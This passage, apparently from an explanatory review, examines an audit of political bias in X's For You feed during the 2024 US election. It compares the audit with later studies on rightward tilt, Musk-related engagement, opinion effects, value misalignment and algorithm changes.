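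Ye and colleagues suggest that X's priority for verified, paying subscribers could be responsible, and they cite a post by Musk. They did not test this, which would mean comparing paying and non-paying users with similar audiences and engagement. They also mention a US Justice Department case about covert Russian funding of political influencers as a reason for concern, but they did not investigate who funds the people in the audit's feeds.

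### What the authors recommend

The audit measured what X showed to test accounts. No person read those feeds, so the audit contains no evidence that the recommendations changed anyone's opinion or vote. According to the November 2024 version, the tilt "could subtly affect user perspectives", especially among people who seldom engage with politics. In the published paper, Ye and colleagues propose studies of real users to find out whether curated feeds change political attitudes over time. They also call for a systematic comparison of bias between in-network and out-of-network posts.

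They recommend that platforms be more open about how algorithms prioritise particular users, especially those who pay. They also want researchers to monitor algorithms and develop transparency standards for elections, public health crises and periods of social unrest. If X disclosed which posts its system considered and how it scored them, researchers could help address the main gap in the audit's evidence by checking whether right-leaning posts ranked higher than others with the same predicted engagement.

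They also propose diversity constraints, rules that would balance exposure between popular and less popular users. These rules would address the concentration of exposure but would not necessarily make a feed more politically balanced. In the audit, the neutral accounts had the most evenly spread exposure of any group, yet Ye and colleagues found the rightward tilt in those accounts' feeds.

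## Reactions to the audit and evidence from other studies

Later researchers mostly cite the audit as one of several studies that found a rightward tilt on Twitter or X. Ye and colleagues, who ran the audit, claimed less than that, because they found the tilt only in the feeds of neutral test accounts. Studies that compare the For You feed with the chronological feed provide better evidence of a general tilt.

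### How later papers cite the audit

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, misreport the audit as finding that "right-leaning accounts benefited the most from out-of-network exposures". Ye and colleagues found that exposure was most unequal in the feeds of right-leaning test accounts, which doesn't show whether right-leaning people who post gained more exposure than left-leaning ones. When they compared the two sides' amplification, the left's was slightly greater. The mistake is easy to make because Ye and colleagues use "accounts" both for the people who post and for the test accounts that received the posts.

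Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) first describe the audit accurately in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, noting that the tilt appeared for accounts that follow nobody. Later they leave out that restriction and cite the audit as evidence that right-leaning political figures benefit more from amplification. Three researchers worked on both of these papers, so the papers are not fully independent readings of the audit.

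Morosini and colleagues cite the audit mainly for its method. They also cite it when using follower counts to check whether the feed favours people with large audiences, although Ye and colleagues instead measured how unevenly the feed spread exposure.

### A jump in engagement in July 2024

The audit began in October 2024, so it cannot show whether X changed its algorithm earlier in the campaign. Graham and Andrejevic, media researchers at two Australian universities, looked for such a change in public engagement counts. They compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent users, then compared Republican-leaning users with Democratic-leaning ones. Musk's posts in the study date from 1 January to 25 October 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The X algorithm rewarded Elon Musk and Republicans*.

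They found a sudden change around 13 July, the day Trump was shot and Musk endorsed him. According to Graham, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for other users. Right-leaning users also gained visibility compared with progressive ones.

Graham and Andrejevic released the work as a preprint, and Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes the abstract, in which Graham and Andrejevic write that the jump suggests platform-level changes.

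The jump in engagement with Musk's posts is consistent with a change to the algorithm, but engagement totals alone can't separate that from a surge of public interest. The assassination attempt on Trump and Musk's endorsement of him came at about the same time, and would have drawn attention to Musk's posts under any algorithm. Reposts per view also rose by about 42% and likes per view by about 20%, which suggests that his audience became more enthusiastic. A ranking boost would raise views, but it wouldn't necessarily make each viewer more likely to respond unless X also directed the posts to more receptive people.

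### The For You feed compared with chronological order

Four studies directly compared the For You feed with the chronological feed, and all four found a shift to the right. Two used accounts that researchers controlled. The other two, including *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), used the feeds of real people.

| Study | Period | Whose feeds | Change from chronological to For You |
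|---|---|---|---|
| Duskin and colleagues | 2–25 November 2022 | 18 test accounts | Average author 0.12 further right on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | 11–27 February 2023 | 806 US users | Right-leaning users reached more people, left-leaning users fewer |
| Gauthier and colleagues | July–September 2023 | US users who recorded their feeds | Conservative posts up 2.9 percentage points, liberal posts up 1.0 |
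| Morosini and colleagues | 5–28 November 2024 | 1,120 AI agents | Right-leaning posts up 23.3%, no significant change for left-leaning posts |

Duskin and colleagues started each test account with a single candidate for the US Senate to follow. Twice a day, a program had the account follow six more users, chosen either from people its existing contacts had retweeted or from Twitter's own suggestions. The resulting follow lists were more varied than the audit's 14 political sources.

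The average author differed by 1.54 points between left-leaning and right-leaning follow lists, about 13 times the algorithm's effect. The collection began five days after Musk bought Twitter, so the tilt probably predates most of his changes to the platform. For left-leaning accounts, part of the shift may reflect less political content. Election posts fell from 30.5% of the chronological feed to 24.9% of the algorithmic one, which would pull the average towards the centre. That doesn't explain the result for neutral accounts, whose algorithmic feeds were further right than the people they followed.

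Efstratiou and colleagues used feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from real users, capturing the For You and chronological versions at the same time. In Democrats' For You feeds, right-leaning users appeared about twice as often as the participants' follow lists would predict, but left-leaning users still appeared 2.8 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern a few months later. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their For You feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%.

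A partisan user's feed can therefore contain mostly like-minded posts even while the algorithm shifts it to the right. Ye and colleagues' comparison with balanced test accounts can detect the preference for like-minded posts, but it would miss a tilt that X applied to every feed.

Morosini and colleagues' results are the most useful for judging the audit because the two studies overlapped for two weeks. The researchers gave a language model 14 personas based on census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American voters, and ran 80 accounts for each persona. The model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Over 24 days, the researchers recorded more than 200,000 post impressions.

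Right-leaning posts were 22.3% more common in the For You feed for left-leaning agents and 24.5% more common for right-leaning agents. Left-leaning posts were 17.0% less common for right-leaning agents and did not change significantly for left-leaning agents. Ordinary personalisation would not produce this pattern, since it should have given left-leaning agents more left-leaning posts.

The audit could easily have missed a tilt of this size. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the agents' chronological feeds, so an increase of 23.3% adds only about 3.5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues describe their balanced accounts' recommendations as roughly even, which is too imprecise to rule out such a tilt. The agents' results are also limited because all the accounts were new, they chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, and the study began on the day Trump won the election, when right-leaning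 posts may have been unusually engaging.

### Why the right gained

These results could arise even if X has no rule that favours conservatives. Efstratiou and colleagues tested other explanations by modelling how many more or fewer participants saw each of 2,667 users when the feed changed from chronological to algorithmic. Users gained exposure if they posted more "agitating" material, meaning posts that stir up conflict. On average, 30% of right-leaning users' posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning users and 12% for others. The strongest predictor of the change in exposure was whether Musk had replied to or reposted the user.

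After they controlled for these factors and for verification, right-leaning users no longer had an advantage over politically neutral users, but left-leaning users still lost exposure compared with neutral ones.

Controlling for Musk's attention is also odd. He interacted with 99 of the right-leaning users and 28 of the left-leaning users, when about 48 and 55 would be expected if politics made no difference. If attention from the platform's owner brings exposure and goes mostly to one side, it is one way the platform favours that side. The model is therefore better evidence about how the right gained than about whether X treated the two sides equally. It also explains only about a quarter of the variation in exposure changes, and the researchers do not present it as proof of cause.

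### Commentators, news outlets and paid verification

Other studies support the audit's finding that commentators and influencers were prominent. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations appeared 58.1% less often in the For You feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27.4% more often. The algorithm promoted activists from the participant's own side more strongly, both for Democrats and for everyone else. This result, which comes from real people's feeds, is the closest independent match to the audit's finding on like-minded users.

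It also suggests the pattern predates 2024. In Efstratiou and colleagues' data from February 2023, the Associated Press, the New York Times and the BBC were among the users that lost the most reach in the algorithmic feed. The ten users who reached the most participants there included Jack Posobiec, Ron Filipkowski and catturd2, who all also appeared in the audit's results 20 months later.

Ye and colleagues suggested that the influencers might have been prominent because X prioritizes paying subscribers. In the February 2023 data, paying for verification made no detectable difference to how much exposure a user gained or lost. X may have given subscribers more priority after that, so the suggestion could still be right for 2024, but these studies don't directly support it.

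### Whether the feed changes opinions

The audit could not show whether recommendations affect anyone's views. Gauthier and colleagues tested this by paying 4,965 active US users to use either the For You feed or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They also knew which feed each person had used before.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to For You moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, there was a small shift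 of 0.12 standard deviations. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had started with the For You feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow, and those follows remain after it is switched off. People who switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative activists, and anyone who follows an activist still sees that activist's posts in the chronological feed.

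Another possible explanation is that people who chose the chronological feed reacted differently from those who kept the For You feed, which X shows by default. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

The experiment makes Ye and colleagues' concern about new users more plausible, because it shows that recommendations can influence whom people follow. But the participants were active users who already had follow lists, and the effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment also took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump. It can't be used to estimate how many opinions or votes X changed in 2024.

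### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the audit. In September and October 2024, the researchers recorded the feeds of 715 US users and asked them about their values. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation for each person, which is 1 if the feed favours values in the same order as the person does and −1 if the order is reversed.

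Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. Among the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts, the correlation was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A second study also found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

This conflicts with the audit less than it seems to, because Epstein and colleagues studied only in-network posts, while Ye and colleagues studied out-of-network ones. Ye and colleagues also classified the politics of the person posting, not the values in the post. If a liberal commentator warns that Trump is a threat to national security, the audit would count the post as like-minded content for a Democrat. But the post also expresses concern for security, a value that Democrat may rank well below caring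 or protecting nature.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not match theirs. In the 2023 ranking formula, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore lead the system to show them more of those posts.

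The direct evidence for this is thin. The researchers had 961 engagement events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies, which would be about 65. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

The audit's test accounts never replied to anyone, so they could not have started such a loop. But this probably isn't the main reason the audit found no general tilt against left-leaning accounts. Morosini and colleagues' agents never replied either, yet the left-leaning ones saw 22.3% more right-leaning content in the For You feed than in the chronological one. Duskin and colleagues' test accounts only followed people, and their feeds also shifted to the right.

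A silent account can still receive posts that provoke arguments, because X's predictions draw on how other people behave. The agents sometimes opened the replies to a post, which X may have treated as interest, but Duskin and colleagues' accounts did not. The audit's choice of baseline is the more likely explanation. Replying might still have had a further effect that the audit missed.

Researchers could check this by giving pairs of test accounts the same follow list and having only one account in each pair argue with opponents, but that would mean posting to real people. Duskin and colleagues avoided all engagement, partly because they did not want to spread misleading election posts. Morosini and colleagues say that agents that post would need much more careful ethical review.

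### Changes to the algorithm since 2024

X has since changed how it treats replies. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that the system had favoured replies, and wrote that predicted replies had been the biggest reason people saw "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. In July, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account comes without published data, but it supports the idea that angry replies had been shaping people's feeds.

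The change limits what we can learn about X today from the audit, and its effect probably varies between kinds of users. Bier did not define "friend". If the word means anyone a user follows, the change would favour in-network posts and leave less room for the out-of-network recommendations that Ye and colleagues studied. If it means two people who follow each other, the change would have little effect on accounts like the audit's, since Kamala Harris and the news outlets were unlikely to follow them back. A neutral account follows nobody, so this change would not alter its feed under either definition.

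X has also published newer code for its recommendation system, but Morosini and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify it without the trained models and the data X feeds into them. The 2023 release had a similar problem. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that it included labels for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Musk had written a post. X probably used these labels for testing and monitoring, but nobody could tell from the code alone whether or how they affected the feed. Finding out how the current system treats political posts would take a new audit, and at least some of its test accounts would need connections to other users.
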